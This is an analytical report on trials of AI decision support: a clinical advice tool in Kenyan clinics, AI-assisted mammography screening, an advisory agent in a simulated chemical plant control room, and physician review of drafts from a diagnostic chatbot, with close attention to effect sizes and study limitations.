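Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the officers in each clinic access to AI Consult, and the tool ran silently for the others. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

To see whether officers were acting on the advice, Penda tracked the share of visits in which the tool's last check of any part of the notes was still red, meaning a serious alert was unresolved. At first, this share was about 35% to 40% both for officers who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't, so seeing them made little difference. Penda's reviewers judged the alerts generally sound and concluded that the problem was how officers were responding to them.

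From March, Penda promoted the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic showed others how they used it, and training sessions covered real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert. Managers coached officers individually and told them how often their visits ended with a red alert unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of such visits fell to about 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The officers who most often left alerts unresolved improved least, and got worse again towards the end.

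Officers also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits with a red response on the first check of at least one part of the notes fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and did not fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool was teaching officers to avoid common mistakes. Some officers may also have learned what to write to avoid red alerts, especially since managers were ranking them on these alerts.

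### Fewer errors in the notes

To measure quality of care, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. Officers with access made fewer errors of each of the four types the physicians rated. The error rates in the table are calculated from the reported reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in the first month |
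|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% (not significant) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% (not significant) |

In the first month, Penda's campaign had not yet started and the tool was still changing. Nearly all of the benefit for diagnosis and treatment appeared after that month. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might therefore see much smaller gains, although better software could also explain part of the improvement.

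A serious limitation of these results is that the raters saw only the notes, which are what AI Consult comments on. If an alert prompts an officer to write down an examination she had already done, the visit will look better to a rater even though the patient received the same care. Two physicians rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with agreement scores between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, it found a larger reduction in treatment errors, 22% compared with the physicians' 13%. The physicians' figure is safer to use because another OpenAI model had shaped the notes in one group.

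The colours matched the ratings fairly well for treatment. Raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. By the raters' standard, an officer who took a green tick as proof that her treatment plan was sound would have been wrong about a third of the time. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relationship with the error rate.

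Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who had seen an officer with AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients did not answer. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

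A larger test of whether AI Consult helps patients began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

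The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the range of plausible values ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither result shows that the tool reduced treatment failure. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were spread so unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI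 group and 401 in the control group.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths.

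Officers with AI Consult again wrote better notes, and reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to rate these officers' diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. But the researchers found no significant difference in several specific decisions, including correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever and new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Some of these patient groups were small, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it adds to the suspicion that the notes improved more than the care did. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

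Outcomes likely also stayed the same despite better notes because most of the errors physicians find in notes evidently do not make treatment fail within two weeks. In the earlier study, raters found a treatment error in about half of all visits, but in the trial treatment failed for only about one patient in fifty. Preventing some of these errors will therefore barely change the failure rate.

A few of the prevented errors may matter a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer in Nairobi heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She said she would have missed it "on any other day" and credited AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case can't show how often this happens, but a trial that counts treatment failures over 14 days could easily miss the benefit of finding a heart defect early.

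Officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 28% of cases. Some officers may have had good reasons that they didn't record in the notes, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

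Unlike Penda's earlier campaign, the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect. Some officers in the control group may also have used AI Consult during the earlier rollout and kept the habits they learned from it. Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, as Agweyu and colleagues expect, but that would not help patients whose clinicians ignore the alerts.

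In *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the University of Birmingham described the tool, AI Consult, as safe. Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths in the trial to AI Consult, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

### Breast screening: stronger evidence for a narrower tool

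The MASAI trial in Sweden offers much stronger evidence about AI in live care, but its software isn't an agent. It scores mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, and highlights suspicious areas. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but in MASAI the number depended on the AI's risk score. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software therefore allocated radiologists' time as well as advising them.

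*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main outcome was interval cancer, a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers are a good test of a screening tool because a better reading would have caught many of them.

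There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading, a difference of about 11 cases between groups of 53,000 women each. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if it could plausibly raise the rate by no more than 20%. The data were consistent with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the method narrowly met that standard. AusDoc's headline that AI cut interval cancers by 12% therefore claims too much, because a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

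Other results favoured AI more clearly. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both methods cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Lund University, the trial's home institution, reports in *AI support in breast cancer screening* that with AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening detected 29% more cancers.

Sensitivity, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Finding more cancers at screening therefore raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of those extra cancers might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. However, the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 compared with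 48) or of more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), which is consistent with the AI finding dangerous cancers earlier.

This is a good result for a health service short of radiologists, because the AI method was no worse than standard reading by the trial's own test and took much less of the radiologists' time. The trial provides little evidence about how a clinician would use open-ended advice on a whole patient, since the software assessed only one kind of image and radiologists made the final decision.

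### What researchers have measured

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. It found the clearest benefits when AI helped with a well-defined step, such as prioritising urgent cases, highlighting part of an image or drafting text, and the clinician remained responsible for the final decision. Frequent false alarms and tools that fitted poorly into the working day could add work.

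MASAI and AI Consult fit this pattern. Scoring a mammogram is a bounded step, while checking a primary care visit can involve almost any disease. But success is also easier to measure on bounded tasks, which may explain part of their apparent advantage. A biopsy can confirm a suspected breast cancer, and many missed cancers are found within two years, whereas physicians often disagree about whether a primary care visit went well.

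The evidence also leans towards diagnosis, the subject of 88 of the 140 studies. Only 26 looked at treatment decisions, and just four of those judged effectiveness by what happened to patients. Overall, 121 studies (86%) reported positive results, but Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as the chance that a tool will work. A study could count as positive because clinicians made more accurate diagnoses, worked faster or liked the tool. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI decision support in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. They describe the results as mixed, often without a clear reason why one tool helped and another did not.

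Strong and colleagues suggest encouraging clinicians to reason independently before they see an AI's recommendation, so that they stay alert and keep their skills. This conflicts with the experiments in which clinicians scored higher with early advice. Both could be right, because an hour-long test can't measure how a year of reading the AI's answer first affects a physician's own judgement. For now, it seems sensible to let clinicians answer first when there is time and the aim is for the clinician and the AI to catch each other's mistakes. Early advice makes more sense when the AI is known to outperform its users on that task.

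Far fewer studies have tested whether clinicians can tell when to believe the advice. Of the 140 studies, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied at least partly on clinicians' own reports of it. Only six measured calibration. Trials that deliberately give clinicians wrong advice test that ability more directly.

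## Agents that advise control room operators

A chemical process keeps changing while the operator reads, whereas an officer at a Penda clinic could read a red alert while the patient waited. Advice to operators therefore has to arrive early and stand out from alarms that may already be sounding. Researchers often test such advice in simulators, where they can cause the same fault for every participant. One simulated formaldehyde plant has produced unusually detailed results, which are less favourable to AI advice than some published summaries suggest.

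### From sensor readings to a suggested step

An advisory agent starts with the sensor history that the distributed control system already records. It looks for a departure from normal operation, then predicts where the process is heading or diagnoses a fault that would explain the readings. Some tools, like the steam forecast at Port Arthur, stop there. Others also suggest a change, such as a new setpoint, which the operator can then enter.

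In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built an agent that covers the whole sequence for a simulated plant making formaldehyde from methanol and air. Two of their three test faults involve the methanol storage tank. Nitrogen flows into the tank to maintain the pressure while a pump draws methanol out. If too little nitrogen arrives, the pressure falls and the tank can implode.

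The core of the agent is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that connects measurements, possible faults, the operator's options and the cost of each outcome. It finds faults by looking for readings that don't belong together. For readings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, the measure of conflict is

conf = log [ P(*e*₁) × … × P(*e*ₙ) / P(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) ]

A value above zero means the readings are less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. Suppose automatic nitrogen control is on 90% of the time and nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time (invented numbers). If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 4.5% of the time. If the probability under the model is only 0.1%, the ratio of 4.5% to 0.1% is 45, its logarithm is positive, and the agent flags a conflict. It then checks whether assuming a particular fault, such as a failed valve control, would remove the conflict.

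The agent recommends the remedy with the lowest expected cost, which it calculates by weighting the cost of each possible outcome by its probability. Mietkiewicz and colleagues priced a tank explosion at about $1 million, so a 2% chance of one adds about $20,000 to an option's expected cost. The model forecasts in ten one-minute steps, so the agent can warn of trouble up to ten minutes ahead.

The diagram gives settings as ranges, so a separate component, trained by reinforcement learning, picks an exact value. When the tank's pressure control failed, the diagram recommended switching to manual and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour, and the trained component proposed 5.6. If it had proposed a value outside the range, the operator would have seen only the range. Hiding such values is a sensible safeguard, because engineers can inspect how the diagram reaches its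 recommendations but can't do the same for the trained component.

Diagnosis can take more than one attempt. If the main nitrogen supply fails, the agent first detects the same low flow and diagnoses a control fault. After ten seconds it checks again, finds the flow still low, and recommends the backup supply instead. An operator could take this change for indecision, so it helps that the agent also displays the detected fault and its possible consequences.

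### Alarm floods and rationalisation

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can assess them. One failed pump can disturb flows, levels and temperatures further along the process, and each disturbance may set off more alarms. The alarm that points to the pump may then be in the middle of a long list.

In alarm rationalisation, engineers review each of a plant's alarms to decide whether it calls for action by the operator, at what limit it should sound, how urgent it is and what the operator should do. They remove or downgrade alarms that call for no action.

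Poor alarms and displays can contribute to disasters. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) cites the fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England, where overlapping displays made some critical alarms hard to identify. It also cites the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, where investigators reported widespread false alarms and outdated procedures.

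An agent could help during an alarm flood by identifying the likely cause or the most urgent alarm, but its own messages could also add to the overload, much as excessive alerts do in hospitals. Alarm rationalisation is a useful baseline for comparison because it addresses the same problem without AI.

### Four groups at a simulated plant

The formaldehyde experiment makes this comparison possible. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, describe 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25. The researchers divided them into four groups and gave each group one more form of support than the last:

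- The basic group had unprioritised alarms and a paper booklet of procedures.
- The next group had the same booklet but prioritised alarms.
- Another group had prioritised alarms and read the procedures on a screen.
- The last group had all of this plus advice from the AI agent.

The simulator had 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant. Rationalisation here mainly meant showing prioritised alarms in yellow, orange or red according to urgency, while the basic group saw every alarm in white. A real rationalisation project would go much further.

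After training, each participant faced three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In the pressure-control fault, they had to set the tank's nitrogen flow by hand. In the nitrogen-supply fault, they had to switch to a backup that took two minutes to start, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime so the pressure fell more slowly. The cooling fault was the hardest. It caused an alarm flood, and nobody could repair it from the control room. Participants had to call a supervisor, who sent a field operator, and keep the reactor from overheating until the repair was due.

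Several papers draw on this experiment, so they should not count as separate evidence. Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) analysed 48 people, 23 without AI advice and 25 with it, and took their timing results from 21 in each group. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed 87 of the 92 volunteers, including 21 with on-screen procedures and 21 with AI advice. One table in the 2024 paper labels its two groups G3 and G4, as the larger study does. The statistical results also nearly match. For example, the p-values for reaction time in the cooling fault are 0.14 in one paper and 0.153 in the other. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect.) The papers almost certainly share participants, although the larger study had four groups of 23, and two of those would total 46 people rather than 48.

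### Faster reactions to the simpler faults

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured reaction time from the start of a fault until the participant switched the affected control from automatic to manual. With AI advice, the mean fell from 276 to 107 seconds in the pressure-control fault and from 267 to 63 seconds in the nitrogen-supply fault. It also fell in the cooling fault, from 190 to 117 seconds, but that difference was not statistically significant.

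These gains are large but varied a lot between people. In the pressure-control fault, reaction times with advice averaged 107 seconds with a standard deviation of 131 seconds, so some participants must have reacted very quickly while others took about as long as people without advice.

Earlier detection probably accounts for much of the improvement. The agent could flag a fault as soon as the nitrogen flow looked wrong, while participants without it were more likely to wait for a low-pressure alarm. A simple alarm for the same problem with the flow might have saved much of the time without any recommendations. The experiment can't separate the effect of the early warning from that of the recommended steps, because the AI group received both.

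The four-group analysis by Amazu and colleagues found further benefits over on-screen procedures alone. During the pressure-control fault, participants with AI advice set off fewer alarms, restored the pressure sooner and opened fewer procedures. During the nitrogen-supply fault, they set the pump's power more accurately and the consequences for the tank were less severe. But the share of participants who failed did not differ significantly in any of the three faults, and almost everyone managed the pressure-control fault with or without advice.

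Amazu and colleagues also tested which measurements could predict failure. The number of alarms was the best predictor, followed by which fault the participant faced. Reaction time did not help predict failure in either of their two models. This weakens the experiment's most impressive result, because the agent's largest effect was on reaction time. Quick reactions could still matter in a real plant, where operators may have less time to respond to a fault than they had in the simulator.

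The hope is that such models could use a plant's own logs to identify operators who need help. The better model classified 89.5% of cases correctly and caught 78% of failures. But it used totals from the whole session, and a high alarm count can result from failure as well as warn of it. A model for live use would have to rely on data from the first few minutes alone.

### Prioritised alarms and AI advice in a flood

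Amazu and colleagues estimated each group's probability of success with a Bayesian network, a model of how the recorded variables depend on one another.

| Support | Pressure-control fault | Nitrogen-supply fault | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprioritised alarms, paper procedures | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
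| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.31 |

In the flood, the group with coloured alarms and a paper booklet did much better than the group with the most advanced set-up. But the gap between 0.52 and 0.31 is not a fair measure of the AI, because the two groups also used different procedures. It is fairer to compare the most advanced set-up with the group that had on-screen procedures (0.36), and the failure rates of those two groups did not differ significantly.

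Adding priorities to the alarms was the only change that significantly reduced failures in the flood (p = 0.034). This result is somewhat uncertain because Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests on that pair of groups, and one or two would probably have reached significance by chance.

Their logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, ranks the groups differently. Its estimates for the flood rise from 0.31 in the basic group to 0.38, 0.43 and then 0.45 with AI advice. But this model appears to code the groups as the numbers 1 to 4 and fit a single coefficient to them. That pushes the estimates towards a steady rise or fall across the groups, so the model would be unlikely to rank the second group best even if it was. The Bayesian network's ranking is more believable because it can treat each group separately, but neither ranking is secure with just over 20 people in each group.

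One result may count against the AI. For the cooling fault, Mietkiewicz and colleagues list a mean response time of 788 seconds without advice and 680 seconds with it, and they generally treat shorter times as better. But Amazu and colleagues explain that the measure for this fault is survival time, which is how long the participant kept the reactor's temperature under control, up to 1,080 seconds. If both papers used the same measure, participants with AI advice lost control nearly two minutes sooner on average. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it is no evidence of a benefit.

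The agent's design may explain why it helped less here. Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered it infeasible to model the whole process for the cooling fault, so their model covered only part of it. The agent also first recommended a manual adjustment that could not solve the problem, and only then told the participant to call the supervisor. This advice added to what the participant had to read during the alarm flood.

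All three tests also favoured the agent because its designers had built its models for these particular faults. The results are therefore little evidence of how well operators would perform when the agent misdiagnosed a fault its designers had not foreseen.

### Effects on situation awareness

Advice that tells operators what to do could leave them knowing less about what is happening. Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested this with two measures. After each fault, participants rated their own situation awareness on a questionnaire called SART, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. During each fault, researchers also asked them about the current state of the plant and what would happen next, a method called SPAM. The AI group scored significantly lower on the second measure overall, and on monitoring and intervention in particular. It also scored lower on planning, but not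 significantly.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the agent, while those who followed ordinary procedures took longer but understood the situation better. This is plausible because each procedure in the simulator began with troubleshooting steps that made the participant look for the cause, while the agent's shorter instructions went almost straight to the remedy.

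But the SPAM comparison has a serious flaw. Amazu and colleagues, who published the data, report that researchers questioned the other groups at set times, especially in the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, but questioned the AI group immediately after particular actions. Someone who has just changed a setpoint may be watching for its effect and paying less attention to the rest of the plant. The lower scores could come from the advice, the timing of the questions, or both.

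In contrast, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), from the same project, reports that the system increased situation awareness. It is based on 47 participants, who were probably mostly the same people. The experiment doesn't establish whether the advice harmed situation awareness, because one measure didn't change, another was compromised by its timing, and the two papers disagree.

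In the four-group analysis, participants who rated their own awareness higher were much less likely to fail, and adding SPAM scores did not usefully improve the prediction. But participants rated themselves after each fault, when they often knew how they had done, so failing may have lowered their ratings.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators use AI advice when they don't have time for the usual procedures, and be encouraged to work through the procedures when they do. This would help them keep practising diagnosis. The recommendation fits poorly with the results, though, because the advice showed no clear benefit in the alarm flood, when operators are most likely to be short of time.

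A follow-up experiment could test over-reliance more directly. The simulator recorded whether participants adopted the agent's recommendations, so researchers could include some wrong ones and count how many participants followed them. Researchers could also question every group at the same moments.

### The claim about workload

Mietkiewicz and colleagues state in their abstract that the agent can reduce cognitive workload, but their questionnaire results give this claim little support. They used the NASA Task Load Index, which asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The overall score did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the six ratings, only frustration differed significantly, and it was lower with AI advice. Lower frustration benefits someone on a long shift, but it isn't a reduction in mental work.

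In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) cite lower heart rates in the AI group as a sign of reduced workload. The difference was borderline, with a p-value of 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another, and it was not significant when they adjusted for each person's resting heart rate. Skin temperature and the skin's electrical activity, which rises with stress, did not differ significantly either.

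The best evidence for a lighter workload is pupil size, since pupils tend to widen with mental effort. While a critical alarm was active, pupils were significantly smaller in the AI group, with adjusted means of about 3.3 compared with 3.5 to 3.6 in the other group. But pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the AI group had an extra panel to look at. The 41 people in this analysis came from the same experiment, so it doesn't replicate the result. Overall, AI advice made the work less frustrating and may have made it less demanding.

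### From students to experienced operators

The participants' inexperience limits what the formaldehyde results can show about working operators. Experienced operators might notice a low nitrogen flow long before an alarm, so an agent would save them less time. They might also be better at spotting bad advice. But they would have habits and other duties that the students lacked, and could ignore an agent that interrupted their work.

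Older research on nuclear plants has the same limitation. Abbas and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out that the researchers did not measure situation awareness, so they could not tell whether deciding faster reduced it.

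*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a study in a more realistic electricity grid setting, a replica utility control room with 16 operator consoles and a wall of 40 monitors at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers sought participants with substantial expertise in contingency analysis, working out what would happen to the grid if a line or generator failed. Because of COVID restrictions, they studied individuals instead of full teams. This leaves out an important safeguard, because a colleague may question a recommendation that one operator would have accepted.

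### Port Arthur, use by use

The Port Arthur pilot involves experienced operators and real faults, which the simulator lacked, but its measurements are much weaker. The refinery can process 238,000 barrels of crude oil a day. TotalEnergies started with the coker because coker operators make frequent decisions under tight schedules and could benefit from earlier information. The table lists the four uses that refinery engineer Thomas Klein presented, according to Control Global.

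| Use | What operators receive | Reported result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam disturbances | Warning of a pressure dip | 10 to 18 minutes' more notice; operators acted on at least two alerts | Project closed after a year |
| Coke drums | Drum status and warnings about timing | 75% accuracy | Not retained |
| Heater tubes | Early signs of coke build-up and advice on when to clear it | About 75% accuracy | Considered promising |
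| Alarm guidance | Past events and responses relevant to an alarm | In place on more than 300 tags | Extended evaluation |

These are the customer's own figures, given at the vendor's conference. They don't include counts of false steam warnings or missed dips, so readers cannot tell how far an operator should trust an alert. They are also not entirely consistent, because Klein gave the average extra notice as about 18 minutes, which is the top of the range he reported.

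The first version of the steam model was reasonably accurate but gave little warning. It improved after engineers added inputs for how much the pressure was fluctuating, how fast it was changing, whether that change was speeding up, and how far the pressure was from the threshold. These inputs make sense because a slightly low pressure that is falling faster and faster is more worrying than a lower one that is steady.

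The drum and heater models were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone would not have shown which was worth keeping. Coke collects in large drums that operators must switch and empty on a schedule. Operators using the drum model still had to weigh the conditions it left out. The heater model updated its forecast every two hours over a month-long cycle, so one poor forecast did little harm.

The alarm guidance is the most similar of the four to the agent in the formaldehyde plant. The guidance shows operators which response worked best in the past. Site experts checked and approved it. Klein considered it especially valuable for new operators and those still working their way up to the console. He said experienced operators can often anticipate an alarm from current conditions.

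New operators may also be the least able to tell when the guidance doesn't apply. Experts can confirm in advance that a response suits a particular alarm, but not that it suits every combination of faults that might trigger the alarm. Guidance based on past events will be weakest when something happens for the first time. In an alarm flood, operators need to know which alarm to deal with first, and good advice on each one may not tell them.

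Klein said he had been pessimistic about AI but came to think it had a place on the coker's console. He warned that it was "not plug-and-play" and advised other plants to involve operators from the beginning. TotalEnergies could also use the extended evaluation to replay past alarm floods on a training simulator, with some new operators using the guidance and others using only prioritised alarms. Including a few events that the guidance doesn't fit would show whether the operators using it notice.

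## Agents that prepare actions for a professional to approve

At an approval gate, the agent writes an order and a doctor releases it. This could save a lot of time, but she can no longer notice problems while writing the order, and instead has to find mistakes in work she did not do. Studies of AI-drafted case notes, visit notes and replies to patients suggest that professionals find this harder than it sounds.

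### From draft to release

Suppose a patient writes to her clinic to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. An agent reads the message, fetches her medication list and latest kidney test, and finds that she takes a blood pressure drug that can harm the kidneys when combined with ibuprofen. It drafts two things, a reply suggesting paracetamol and an order for a new kidney test. Both drafts wait in the doctor's inbox until the doctor has read them alongside the records, made any changes needed and approved them. The reply then goes to the patient and the order to the laboratory.

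In a plant, an agent could follow a similar sequence to prepare a work order, the document that sends a maintenance crew to a piece of equipment. It might detect rising vibration on a pump, look up when the crew last replaced the bearing, and draft an order to inspect it. The order would enter the schedule once a supervisor approved it.

A reviewer who sees only the draft can't check much. The reply about ibuprofen would read just as well if the agent had fetched another patient's medication list. She needs to see the facts behind the draft, with their sources and dates, and what the agent looked for but did not find, because "no allergies" can mean that the patient has none or that nobody asked. She also needs to see exactly what her approval will release, including the patient's name and the dose.

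A clinician should be able to change one part of a draft and keep the rest, since a sound diagnosis can come with a poor plan. She must also be able to refuse the draft easily. If refusing means starting from scratch at the end of a long day, she may approve a draft she would otherwise have rejected. There also has to be a next step after a refusal, perhaps passing the case to a colleague or asking the patient a question.

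### When review reduces errors

Some arithmetic shows when an approval gate makes the work safer. Let *e* be the share of the agent's drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct drafts that she spoils, for example by deleting a warning that the patient needed. If all errors do equal harm, the error rate after review is

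*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. Without review, the error rate would be *e*, so review helps only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

The table works through two invented cases, each with 10,000 drafts.

| | Less accurate agent | More accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rate (*e*) | 5% | 1% |
| Reviewer's catch rate (*c*) | 60% | 30% |
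| Rate of spoiling correct drafts (*f*) | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong drafts | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 200 | 70 |
| Correct drafts the reviewer spoils | 95 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 295 (2.95%) | 169 (1.69%) |

Review removes about two-fifths of the less accurate agent's errors but makes the more accurate agent's work worse. The more accurate agent's reviewer catches a smaller share of errors, which is plausible because people tend to check less carefully when mistakes are rare. But even a very careful reviewer would struggle to improve this agent's work. With *e* and *f* both at 1%, she would have to catch more than 99% of the agent's errors to remove more than she adds. With *e* at 5% and *f* still at 1%, she would only have to catch more than 19%.

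Some errors do more harm than others. The second reviewer catches 30 errors and adds 99, so her work is still worthwhile if the errors she catches are, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as the ones she adds. That could easily be true if she catches overdoses and the errors she adds are mostly poor wording in letters. To know whether its approval step is useful, a hospital therefore has to count both kinds of error and judge how serious they are.

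Reviewing also takes time. In the first case, review prevents one error for about every 49 drafts. If each draft takes a minute to read, the professional spends 49 minutes per error prevented. If she reads twice as fast but catches only 30% of the errors instead of 60%, she spends about 91 minutes per error prevented, nearly twice as long.

Reviewing and correcting an agent's work must also take less time than doing the work by hand. If writing a reply takes *w* minutes, reading a draft takes *t*, and the reviewer discards and rewrites a share *r* of the drafts, each reply takes *t* + *rw* minutes on average. This saves time only if *t* is less than (1 − *r*)*w*. If writing takes four minutes and reading takes one, the reviewer saves time as long as fewer than three-quarters of the drafts are discarded.

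### A physician reviews an AI's interview

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used simulated consultations to test a system that requires a physician to approve all diagnoses and individual recommendations before the patient receives them. The system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. It interviews patients by text but must not give them this advice itself. A separate guardrail agent checks each reply for such advice before it is sent and rewrites the reply if necessary.

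After the interview, g-AMIE writes a case note and a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps. A physician reviews both whenever it suits her. She can send the message, with or without edits, or ask for a follow-up consultation instead. Ten outpatient physicians helped design her screen, which shows the full transcript beside the note. The note has separate sections for what the patient reported, any measurements, the assessment and the plan, and she can edit all of them.

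Actors playing patients went through each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant, two professions that often work under a physician's supervision. The human interviewers followed the same rule against giving advice and wrote the same documents. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had written them, and another 19 physicians rated the results.

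| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Questions about warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI rater | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages the reviewer agreed to send | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

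These are strong results for g-AMIE, but the human groups were at a disadvantage. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and usually discuss that diagnosis with the patient. In this study they had to withhold it and consult by text, with no training for the task. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a measure of how these professionals perform in practice. The study also had no group of physicians consulting as usual, so it can't show whether patients would be better off with the gate than with an ordinary appointment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

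The review step itself was much less successful. The physicians' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. These counts suggest that reviewers can make good drafts worse more often than they correct bad ones. They don't translate exactly into *ec* and (1 − *e*)*f*, because raters scored quality on a scale instead of marking each diagnosis right or wrong.

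Edits improved the human interviewers' diagnoses more often, in 12 scenarios for the early-career physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The formula predicts this, since weaker drafts leave more to correct. Vedadi and colleagues point out that it could also be regression to the mean, where unusually good scores tend to fall on a second rating and unusually poor ones tend to rise, regardless of any edits.

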